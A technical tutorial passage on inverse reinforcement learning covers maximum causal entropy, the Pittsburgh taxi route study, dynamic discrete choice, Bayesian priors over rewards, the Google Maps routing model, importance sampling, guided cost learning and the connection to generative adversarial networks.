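In the two-road town, suppose that main-road blocks are the only feature and that the expert, who tosses a coin each morning, averages 1.5 discounted main-road blocks. A driver who chooses at random at the end of every block also averages $1 + \tfrac12(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 1.5$. This is the most random policy possible, so maximum causal entropy selects it and infers a weight of zero on main-road blocks. Adding switches as a second feature distinguishes the two drivers, because the random driver averages one discounted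 switch and the expert averages half of one. Maximum causal entropy is a principled way to break ties, but with too few features it can still infer a zero reward and miss an obvious habit.

### Predicting taxi routes

When each action has a certain outcome, the values cancel along a whole trajectory, just as they did in the likelihood. Without discounting, the probability of a trajectory becomes

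$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad Z = \exp V_\theta(s_0).$$

In the original form of the method, trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one more unit of return makes a trajectory $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues computed $Z$ with a backward pass through the states and the expected visits with a forward pass, because only the smallest problems have few enough trajectories to list.

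Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, with the same weights for every destination. They dropped about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, noisy or circular, then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

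| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice on ordinary values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning any reward with a noisy expert, and the maximum-entropy form added less. Its advantage was clearer in the probabilities, since on a geometric average it gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that noisy choice on ordinary values did. Maximum margin planning doesn't produce probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues could also apply Bayes' rule to the maximum-entropy probabilities to estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

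They knew of no earlier IRL problem with as much demonstration data. Fifteen years later, the Google Maps study used more than 8,000 times as many trips.

### Where chance misleads the trajectory form

The taxi model treated the road network as deterministic. For environments with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probabilities of its transitions. They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly when the effect is large.

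Gleave and Toyer show this with an example simplified from Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A traveller can reach a goal by a safe path of two certain steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and into a pit the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the pit −100. Without discounting, the trajectory form gives these weights:

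- safe path: $e^1 \approx 2.72$
- shortcut, reaching the goal: $\tfrac12 e^1 \approx 1.36$
- shortcut, falling into the pit: $\tfrac12 e^{-100} \approx 0$

Dividing by the total gives probabilities of two thirds for the safe path, one third for taking the shortcut and avoiding the pit, and almost zero for falling into the pit. No policy can produce these probabilities, because half of all shortcuts end in the pit. In the causal form, the shortcut has value $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-100) = -49.5$ and the safe path has value 1, so a soft-optimal traveller takes the shortcut with probability $e^{-50.5}$, or about 1 in $10^{22}$.

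The two forms differ in how they average over the next state. Without discounting, they value an action as

$$\text{trajectory form: } r + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big], \qquad \text{causal form: } r + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The lucky outcome dominates because the trajectory form exponentiates before averaging. This gives the shortcut a value of $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$, as if success were guaranteed but its reward were reduced by $\ln 2$. The safe path takes one step longer, so with a discount factor below about 0.31, the trajectory form would make the shortcut more likely than the safe path.

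The error also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an expert always takes the safe path. In the trajectory form without discounting, making the pit worse can't raise the probability of the safe path above two thirds, so the danger of the shortcut can't explain the expert's behaviour. To fit the data, the method has to add a fictitious reward for the stop in the middle of the safe path. In the causal form, a sufficiently bad pit can explain the behaviour without that added reward.

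The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Two years after the taxi study, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two entropies are equal when every action has a certain outcome, so the correction doesn't affect the taxi results.

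### The same model in economics

Economists had arrived at the soft value equations two decades earlier. In 1987, John Rust extended a standard model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, creating what economists call *dynamic discrete choice*. The agent in this model always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a *shock*, $\varepsilon(a)$, that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. For example, a driver might take the main road on Tuesday to post a letter, and the choice would look random to an analyst who didn't know about the letter.

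If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability that action $a$ has the highest total is $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. If the shocks also average zero, the expected value of the highest total is the log-sum-exp of the $Q$ values. These are the same equations as before. Kang proves that the two models give the same distribution over trajectories for every reward, so we can't tell them apart using ordinary demonstrations, however many we have.

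These readings still differ in what they imply about the expert's welfare. In the stop-or-go example, adding a second, identical option for going on raises the value of going on by $\ln 2$. If the noise comes from shocks, this gain is real, because the expert can take whichever option suits it better that day. If the noise consists of mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer interpret it, the second option is worth nothing to the expert. Rawat and Rust doubt the literal reading of the entropy bonus, since it isn't clear why people would care how random their own policy is. Anyone who uses an inferred reward to judge whether a change would leave people better off has to choose between these readings on other grounds.

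Rawat and Rust also call the Gumbel assumption restrictive. It is appealing because it gives exact formulas, whereas other distributions, such as the normal, would require heavy computation. The shocks must also be independent over time, an assumption that fails if the driver has a letter to post every day that week.

Rust's estimation method, the *nested fixed point algorithm*, has two loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward parameters to raise the likelihood, and the inner loop solves the soft value equations for each new set of parameters. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that when the reward is linear, this method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL and has the same gradient.

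Sanghvi and colleagues also brought two faster methods from economics to inverse reinforcement learning. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop by estimating the expert's action probabilities directly from the data. They then computed soft values as if the agent would follow those probabilities from then on. For linear rewards, an analyst needs to do the slow part of this calculation only once, but errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by recomputing the probabilities from the fitted reward and repeating the procedure. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, this usually takes fewer than ten rounds and arrives at Rust's estimate if the first guess is close enough.

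### Updating the reward and the policy together

These economic shortcuts work best when the states are few enough to list, which they aren't for a robot with continuous joint angles. Zeng and colleagues start from the same likelihood but write it as a *bi-level* problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

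The upper level fits the reward and the lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for it. Solving the lower level completely before each reward update would mean training a robot from scratch thousands of times. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm takes one step at each level in turn:

1. Compute the soft $Q$ values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, making each action's probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.
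3. Sample one trajectory from the expert and one from the improved policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the policy's total from the expert's, and move $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

If the policy lags behind the reward, the sampled trajectory comes from the wrong policy and biases the gradient. But for a fixed reward, each policy update multiplies the error in the $Q$ values by at most $\gamma$. When the reward also changes, the error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the previous error plus an amount proportional to the latest change in $\theta$. The policy therefore keeps up with the reward if the reward changes slowly enough.

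Zeng and colleagues proved that with reward steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, the average squared length of the likelihood gradient falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. They believe this was the first such guarantee for IRL with nonlinear rewards. The guarantee only ensures that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear, that point is the best reward in the class, but otherwise it may be only a local optimum. The proof also assumes exact $Q$ values, but in the robot experiments they replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

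The experiments used five simulated robots, with one expert trajectory for each. Zeng and colleagues tried one reward that depended only on the state and another that depended on both the state and the action. The methods they compared included behavioural cloning, the adversarial method GAIL, and f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. The scores are average returns over six random seeds.

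| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Likelihood, state-only | Likelihood, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

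The better of the two likelihood versions reached between 84% and 101% of the expert's score, while cloning from one trajectory failed almost completely. The state-only version beat f-IRL on four robots and the state-action version beat it on three, but mostly by only a few per cent. Neither version won on every robot, so someone using the method would have to know in advance which reward class suited the robot.

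Zeng and colleagues also used the state-only reward learned from the ant to train a disabled ant. The disabled ant scored 188, compared with 156 using the reward from f-IRL and 320 using the true reward. The algorithm needs access to the environment throughout training because every reward update requires a fresh trajectory from the current policy.

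## Restricting the class of rewards

Suppose that drivers can choose among three routes taking 1, 2 and 3 hours, and that in 100 trips they take them 70, 20 and 10 times. A very small class of rewards has one adjustable number, the price $w$ of an hour: $r = -w \times \text{hours}$. As in any linear class, the most likely weight makes the model's average feature value equal the observed one, which here is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.4$ hours. Writing $x = e^{-w}$, the condition is

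$$\frac{1 + 2x + 3x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 1.4,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.35$ and $w \approx 1.06$. The fitted model predicts 68, 24 and 8 trips.

A class with a separate reward for each route can fit the counts exactly, with rewards of 0, $\ln(20/70) \approx -1.25$ and $\ln(10/70) \approx -1.95$. But these rewards make the 100 trips only 1.7 times as probable as the one-number model does, and if the one-number model were true, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. With 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the misfit would be overwhelming evidence against the one-number model.

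Now a fourth route opens that takes 1.5 hours. The one-number model predicts that it will attract 29% of trips. A model with a separate reward for each route can't make a prediction, because its rewards only reflect how often drivers took the existing routes. The one-number model can because $w$ is a weight on travel time, which applies to any road. But $w$ is only right if time is what drivers care about. If the fastest route also has the best scenery, the model attributes all of that route's popularity to speed.

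How much a linear class restricts the reward depends on its features. Ratia and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary reward over state-action pairs is linear if each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere.

Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), do this to avoid overfitting, and under some conditions such rewards transfer better to new environments. But the restriction limits which behaviour a reward can explain. In the two-road town, a state-only reward can't penalize switching roads, so a soft-optimal driver chooses the back streets with the same probability from either road. If a real driver leaves the main road half the time but stays on the back streets 90% of the time, no state-only reward can explain the behaviour.

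### A known reward with unknown constraints

Sometimes we know roughly what the expert wants but not what it is forbidden to do. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) keeps the reward fixed and searches for the states, actions or features that the expert must avoid. It uses the trajectory form of the maximum-entropy model, in which forbidding trajectories whose total probability was $q$ multiplies the probability of every remaining trajectory by $1/(1-q)$.

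With $w = 1.06$, if we add a fourth route that would take one hour but that nobody used, the reward predicts that it should get 41% of trips. Forbidding it multiplies the probability of each recorded trip by about 1.7, and that of all 100 trips together by more than $10^{22}$. If the unused route would take six hours, the reward predicts that it should get only 0.3% of trips, but forbidding it still makes all 100 trips together 1.4 times as probable. With no limit on the constraints, the best fit always forbids everything that the demonstrations don't contain.

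Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time. In each round, their algorithm picks the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when a new constraint barely improves the match between the predicted and observed trajectories. After any number of rounds, the chosen constraints eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

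On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the goal would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, the method matched the behaviour closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

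Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, after learning the reward from walks without one. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, and it added three spurious constraints elsewhere. A single violation in the data rules out a constraint, so the method can't learn rules that people usually but not always follow.

### Rewards with few changes or few features

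If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is much worse, since there is a separate reward to infer at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the set of all reward sequences that explain a soft-optimal policy. For any choice of values $\nu_t(s)$ that end at zero, the rewards

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

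reproduce the policy exactly. Shehab and colleagues then pick the simplest sequence in this set, using one of two definitions of simple.

The first is *sparsity*, meaning the reward should change as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes. In a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five true changes, the algorithm found all five when given the exact policy. When given sampled behaviour, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five, and with 200,000 it found about one. It never found more changes than there were.

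The second restriction is *low rank*, which means that the rewards at all times should be weighted sums of a few shared features. The method must also discover these features. If each column of a matrix holds the rewards at one time, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. They tested this on an agent whose interest in two places, home and water, drifted over time. Given the agent's exact policy, the method recovered both features. In two altered grids, the inferred reward predicted behaviour almost as well as the true one, and better than a single reward held constant over time.

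### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A *Gaussian process* makes the softer assumption that states with similar features probably have similar rewards. It treats the rewards as random variables that are more strongly correlated for more similar states, so evidence about one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. A neural network makes no such explicit assumption and can represent very irregular rewards.

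*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) is an early example of using a neural network as the reward class. The algorithm backpropagates the usual likelihood gradient, the difference between the expert's and the learner's state visits, through the network to adjust its weights. The paper compares this method with linear rewards and a Gaussian process on two simulated grids, using demonstrations in which 30% of actions were random.

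In the first grid, the reward depended on the distance to objects of two colours. The linear class couldn't represent it. The Gaussian process learned it from few demonstrations, and the network did as well when given more.

In the second grid, every cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in and around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The network did best on this grid. Changing the colour of one cell can turn the best reward into the worst, so the Gaussian process's assumption of smoothness led to errors. Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained networks on the raw grid without prepared features, which worked but required more demonstrations. All the true rewards were synthetic, so the tests show what each class can represent, but not which is closest to human preferences.

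### A prior over rewards

A class either contains a reward or excludes it. A *prior* instead gives every reward a probability before we see any behaviour, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the demonstrations $D$:

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each reward given the prior and the data. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach as Bayesian IRL. Their likelihood assumes that the expert chooses actions noisily, based on ordinary optimal values multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that measures confidence in the expert. Other models of the expert give other likelihoods, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

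The easiest summary of the posterior to compute is its highest point, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) reward, which maximises $\log p(D \mid r) + \log p(r)$. The second term acts as a penalty on the reward, so common penalties correspond to priors. For the expert who always picks A over B, with $r(B) = 0$, maximising the likelihood alone pushes $r(A)$ to infinity, but each prior below gives a finite value.

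| Prior on $r(A)$ | Equivalent penalty | MAP after one choice | MAP after ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | $r^2/2$ | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | $\lvert r \rvert$ | 0 | 2.20 |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | None within the limits | 5 | 5 |

The Gaussian prior shrinks every reward a little. The Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, keeps a reward at exactly zero until the evidence is strong enough, and it shrinks large rewards less than the Gaussian does. The uniform prior leaves the estimate at whatever limit the analyst chose.

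Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), interpret other methods as MAP inference too, by allowing measures of fit other than the log-likelihood. Under this interpretation, maximum margin planning without its loss term corresponds to a Gaussian prior, while the maximum-entropy method and Syed and Schapire's game correspond to uniform priors.

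A prior matters less as data accumulate. With a Gaussian prior on $w$, the price of an hour, centred on zero with standard deviation 0.5, the MAP value is 0.58 after ten trips in the original proportions, 0.97 after 100 and 1.05 after 1,000. But if the class gives each route a separate, independent reward, no number of trips on the first three routes changes the posterior for the fourth. The MAP reward for the fourth route is then the peak of the prior, and the estimate alone doesn't show that no data informed it.

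### What a full posterior adds and costs

The full posterior would show that the fourth route's reward is still uncertain. A learner can use this uncertainty to decide what to ask the expert. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that requests more demonstrations in the states where the expert's action is most uncertain under the posterior.

The posterior also gives a way to choose a policy. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's return averaged over the posterior equals its return under the posterior's mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected loss.

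Finding that mean takes a lot of computation. The usual approach draws many sample rewards from the posterior, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that each sample requires solving the decision problem again. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by moving between rewards in small steps and updating the optimal policy only when it stops being optimal. They prove that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, but only if the largest allowed reward shrinks as states are added. For a fixed $\alpha$, shrinking the rewards means modelling the expert as more random.

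Choi and Kim also show that the posterior mean can give the wrong policy. In their example, five states form a chain with most of the reward at the right end, and the expert always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, while the MAP reward gives the right policy everywhere. The mean includes many rewards that don't fit the expert's policy, because a noisy model of the expert still gives them some probability. This is compatible with Ramachandran and Amir's result, which guarantees the smallest loss on average over the posterior, not for each possible true reward.

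In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, the policy from the MAP reward lost less return than the policy from the posterior mean in all four comparisons that used the correct Gaussian prior, though three of the gaps were small. They report no posterior means for the classes with 576 and 1,024 weights. Their results also show that weights closer to the true ones can produce a worse policy. With 36 weights, the MAP estimate under a uniform prior was at a distance of 4.45 from the true weights, and its policy lost 0.13 in return. The estimate from maximum margin planning was closer, at 0.85, but its policy lost 10.74.

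### Class size on real roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares reward classes on real behaviour. Its algorithm assumes that drivers choose noisily for a set number of road segments and then follow the best remaining route. This is the maximum-entropy model if the number of noisy segments is unlimited, and Ramachandran and Amir's model if there is only one. Ten noisy segments worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The table gives results for car trips in nine metropolitan areas.

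| Reward class | Parameters worldwide | Routes matched exactly | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | – |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Network plus segment adjustments | 360 million, plus the network | 50.3% | 2.88 |

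Using the largest reward class instead of the smallest raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. With the largest class, replacing this algorithm with maximum entropy or Ramachandran and Amir's model changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the choice of reward class affected accuracy about ten times as much as the choice among these three models of the driver.

The segment adjustments on their own improved accuracy but gave a far worse likelihood, a problem that adding the network fixed. Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked route, whereas the likelihood also penalises a model for giving very low probability to routes that people took. A poor likelihood may be acceptable if the model is only used to recommend a route, but not if it is used to predict how traffic will divide.

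A class with an adjustment for every road segment could easily overfit. Barnes and colleagues start each adjustment at zero and penalise its absolute value, which is the Laplace prior again, so a segment departs from the general pattern only when trips support it. For cars, the worldwide model improved on the hand-tuned baseline by 15.9% in relative terms. For mopeds and scooters, which the study tested only in the nine areas, the relative improvement was 24.1%.

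Those gains apply to roads in the training data. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks and the same network, and a segment's adjustment gives no information about roads elsewhere. Even the shared preferences were partly local, since models trained in one region did worse in others. The trips also came from people using navigation, so some of the learned reward may reflect the app's suggestions rather than the drivers' own preferences.

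### When a very large class is easier to search

A large class can also be hard to search, because the likelihood of a neural reward may have many local optima. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, prove that this difficulty disappears for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units and random starting weights. When $m$ is very large, small changes to many weights are enough to fit the data, and the network's output is almost linear in its weights over that range. The likelihood then behaves nearly as it does for a linear reward, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a point where the gradient is zero is close to the best in the class.

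The proof covers an algorithm that updates the policy and reward together without needing exact $Q$ values, which Zeng and colleagues' earlier guarantee did. It needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so halving the error could take 256 times as many. It also assumes that:

- the number of actions is finite;
- under every policy, the distribution of states settles down quickly, whatever the starting state;
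- the states and actions are well spread out in feature space;
- the soft values satisfy a technical condition that makes the solution unique.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as recovering the true reward, but their bound is on the likelihood. Rewards that lead to the same soft-optimal policy have the same likelihood, so maximizing it can't identify which of them is the true one.

In tests on four simulated robots, with one expert trajectory each, the algorithm scored 1% to 16% higher than f-IRL. These tests were well outside the theorem's conditions because the robots had continuous actions and the reward networks had two hidden layers of just 64 units.

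## Estimating the likelihood by sampling, and the link to generative adversarial networks

When every action has a certain outcome, the maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory with total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ a probability proportional to $\exp R_\theta(\tau)$. The *normalising constant* $Z$, also called the partition function, makes these probabilities sum to 1:

$$Z = \sum_\tau \exp R_\theta(\tau), \qquad \log p_\theta(\tau) = R_\theta(\tau) - \log Z.$$

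A high return is evidence for a reward only if it is high compared with the returns of the other trajectories the expert could have taken, and $Z$ provides that comparison.

Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ exactly because they had a complete map of Pittsburgh's roads. A robot arm has no such map, because its states are continuous and nobody knows exactly how the objects it touches will move. Even with ten possible motor commands at each of 100 steps, there would be $10^{100}$ trajectories to sum over. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids the sum by training a model to infer the expert's goal directly from a demonstration. The more common approach is to estimate $Z$ from a sample of trajectories.

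### Importance sampling

Suppose we can draw trajectories from a distribution $q$ whose probabilities we know. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $q(\tau)$ turns it into an average:

$$Z = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

The ratio inside the average is the *importance weight*. It corrects for uneven sampling by giving more weight to trajectories that $q$ rarely produces.

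If a task has only three trajectories, with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the true value of $Z$ is $e^2 + e + 1 \approx 11.1$. The table shows the average weight under three samplers.

| Chance of drawing returns 2, 1, 0 | Importance weights | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 22.2, 8.2, 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | none, 5.4, 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 11.1, 11.1, 11.1 | 11.1 |

The sampler in the middle row never visits the best trajectory, so its estimate of $Z$ leaves out $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the expert demonstrates that trajectory, its estimated "probability" is $7.4/3.7$, or about 2. Raising the trajectory's reward would increase this number without limit, because the estimate of $Z$ would stay the same.

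*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) states the formal requirement that $q$ must be able to produce everything the target distribution can. Meeting this requirement isn't enough in practice. If the sampler draws the best trajectory 1% of the time, 100 draws will miss it in 37% of experiments and give an estimate of about 3.8. Drawing it once gives 11.1, and drawing it twice gives 18.5.

In the bottom row, the probability of drawing each trajectory is proportional to $\exp R_\theta(\tau)$. Every weight then equals $Z$, so a single draw gives $Z$ exactly. But this sampler is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, so we have to update the sampler as the reward changes during training.

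### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling with a fixed sampler to learn rewards without a model of the environment. Their method starts from a baseline policy, which produces trajectories with probabilities $Q(\tau)$. It looks for the distribution $P$ that is closest to $Q$ and matches the expert's feature totals to within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ for each feature. Closeness here means a small relative entropy, $\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log (P(\tau)/Q(\tau))$. With $f(\tau)$ as a trajectory's feature totals, the solution is

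$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, Q(\tau) \exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\big).$$

The tolerances add a penalty of $\sum_i \epsilon_i |\theta_i|$ on the weights, which has the same effect as a Laplace prior. With fewer demonstrations, the tolerances are wider and the penalty is stronger.

The baseline probability $Q(\tau)$ is the product of the transition probabilities and the baseline's action probabilities, $U(\tau)$. If a policy $\pi$ generates the samples, their probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, multiplied by the action probabilities $\pi(\tau)$. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, leaving the weight

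$$w(\tau) = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} \exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\big).$$

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid in which 30% of moves failed. From ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories, it learned a reward similar to the true one. A maximum-entropy method that first had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples did not recover the large reward at the goal. The two methods did about equally well on a simulated racetrack, where the maximum-entropy method was given every possible next state and had to estimate only the chance of success.

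They also learned a reward for tossing a ball on a string into a cup, using ten recorded human tosses and 290 features. Policies trained on this reward caught the ball every time once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories. The policy search started close to a solution, because it began from other human tosses that had been altered slightly to miss.

### Guided cost learning

Random movements almost never put a peg in a hole or a plate in a rack, so a fixed sampler is a poor guide to $Z$ for such tasks. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let the sampler improve along with the reward, which they represented with a neural network. They worked with costs, but in terms of rewards the algorithm is:

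1. Start with a controller that moves randomly or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller a few times and add the resulting trajectories to a pool.
3. Update the reward using the demonstrations and importance-weighted trajectories from the pool.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, then return to step 2.

Guided cost learning updates the reward during a single run of policy training, instead of solving for a policy inside each reward update. It uses every trajectory to update both the reward and the policy. The entropy bonus in step 4 moves the controller towards the ideal sampler, whose probabilities are proportional to $\exp R_\theta(\tau)$. Since the pool contains trajectories from many controllers, the weights use the average of those controllers' probabilities.

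When training used small batches, Finn and colleagues also had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the objective often grew without limit, as it does in the three-trajectory example when the sampler misses the best trajectory. They didn't know the demonstrations' probabilities under the human's policy, so they approximated them by fitting a Gaussian.

They tested the method on a simulated moving point whose true distribution of trajectories they knew. The full method came close to that distribution. Without importance weights, the learned trajectories had about the right average but varied too much, and without the entropy bonus they did not vary at all.

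The main experiments used a PR2, a research robot, which learned to place a plate in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm themselves. For the plate task, a handwritten cost function made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | New controller trained on the learned reward |
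|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Each pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup. With a simpler reward that had no hidden layers, neither method managed to pour at all.

For pouring, the learned reward was much less useful than the controller trained alongside it. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the samples, which came from a small region around the controller's own movements and so made the reward accurate only there. On hard tasks, they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward, which gives a working robot but no reward to reuse elsewhere.

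The method also used two penalties that limited the kinds of reward it could learn. One encouraged the reward to change at a steady rate along each trajectory, and the other encouraged it to keep rising during a demonstration. Steady progress is a reasonable assumption for placing a plate, but not for a task like walking, which has no end point.

### Generative adversarial networks

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) learns to produce new examples that resemble a set of real ones, such as photographs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea, using two neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, because each side's progress forces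 the other to improve.

Let $p$ be the distribution of real examples and $q$ the generator's distribution. The two networks optimise the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_q \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

A particular example $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$, which is largest when

$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

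If the generator matches the data exactly, the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an exact match is the generator's only optimum when both networks can represent any function.

In the three-trajectory task, suppose the expert is soft-optimal, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the learner picks all three equally often. The best discriminator outputs 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21. Its odds, $D/(1-D)$, equal $p/q$, the expert's probability divided by the learner's, so multiplying them by the learner's known probability of 1/3 gives the expert's probabilities. The logarithms of those probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the true returns of 2, 1 and 0, each minus $\log Z \approx 2.41$. The discriminator and the learner's probabilities are therefore enough to recover the returns up to a constant.

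### How training the classifier fits the reward

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, build this calculation into the discriminator:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau) + q(\tau)}.$$

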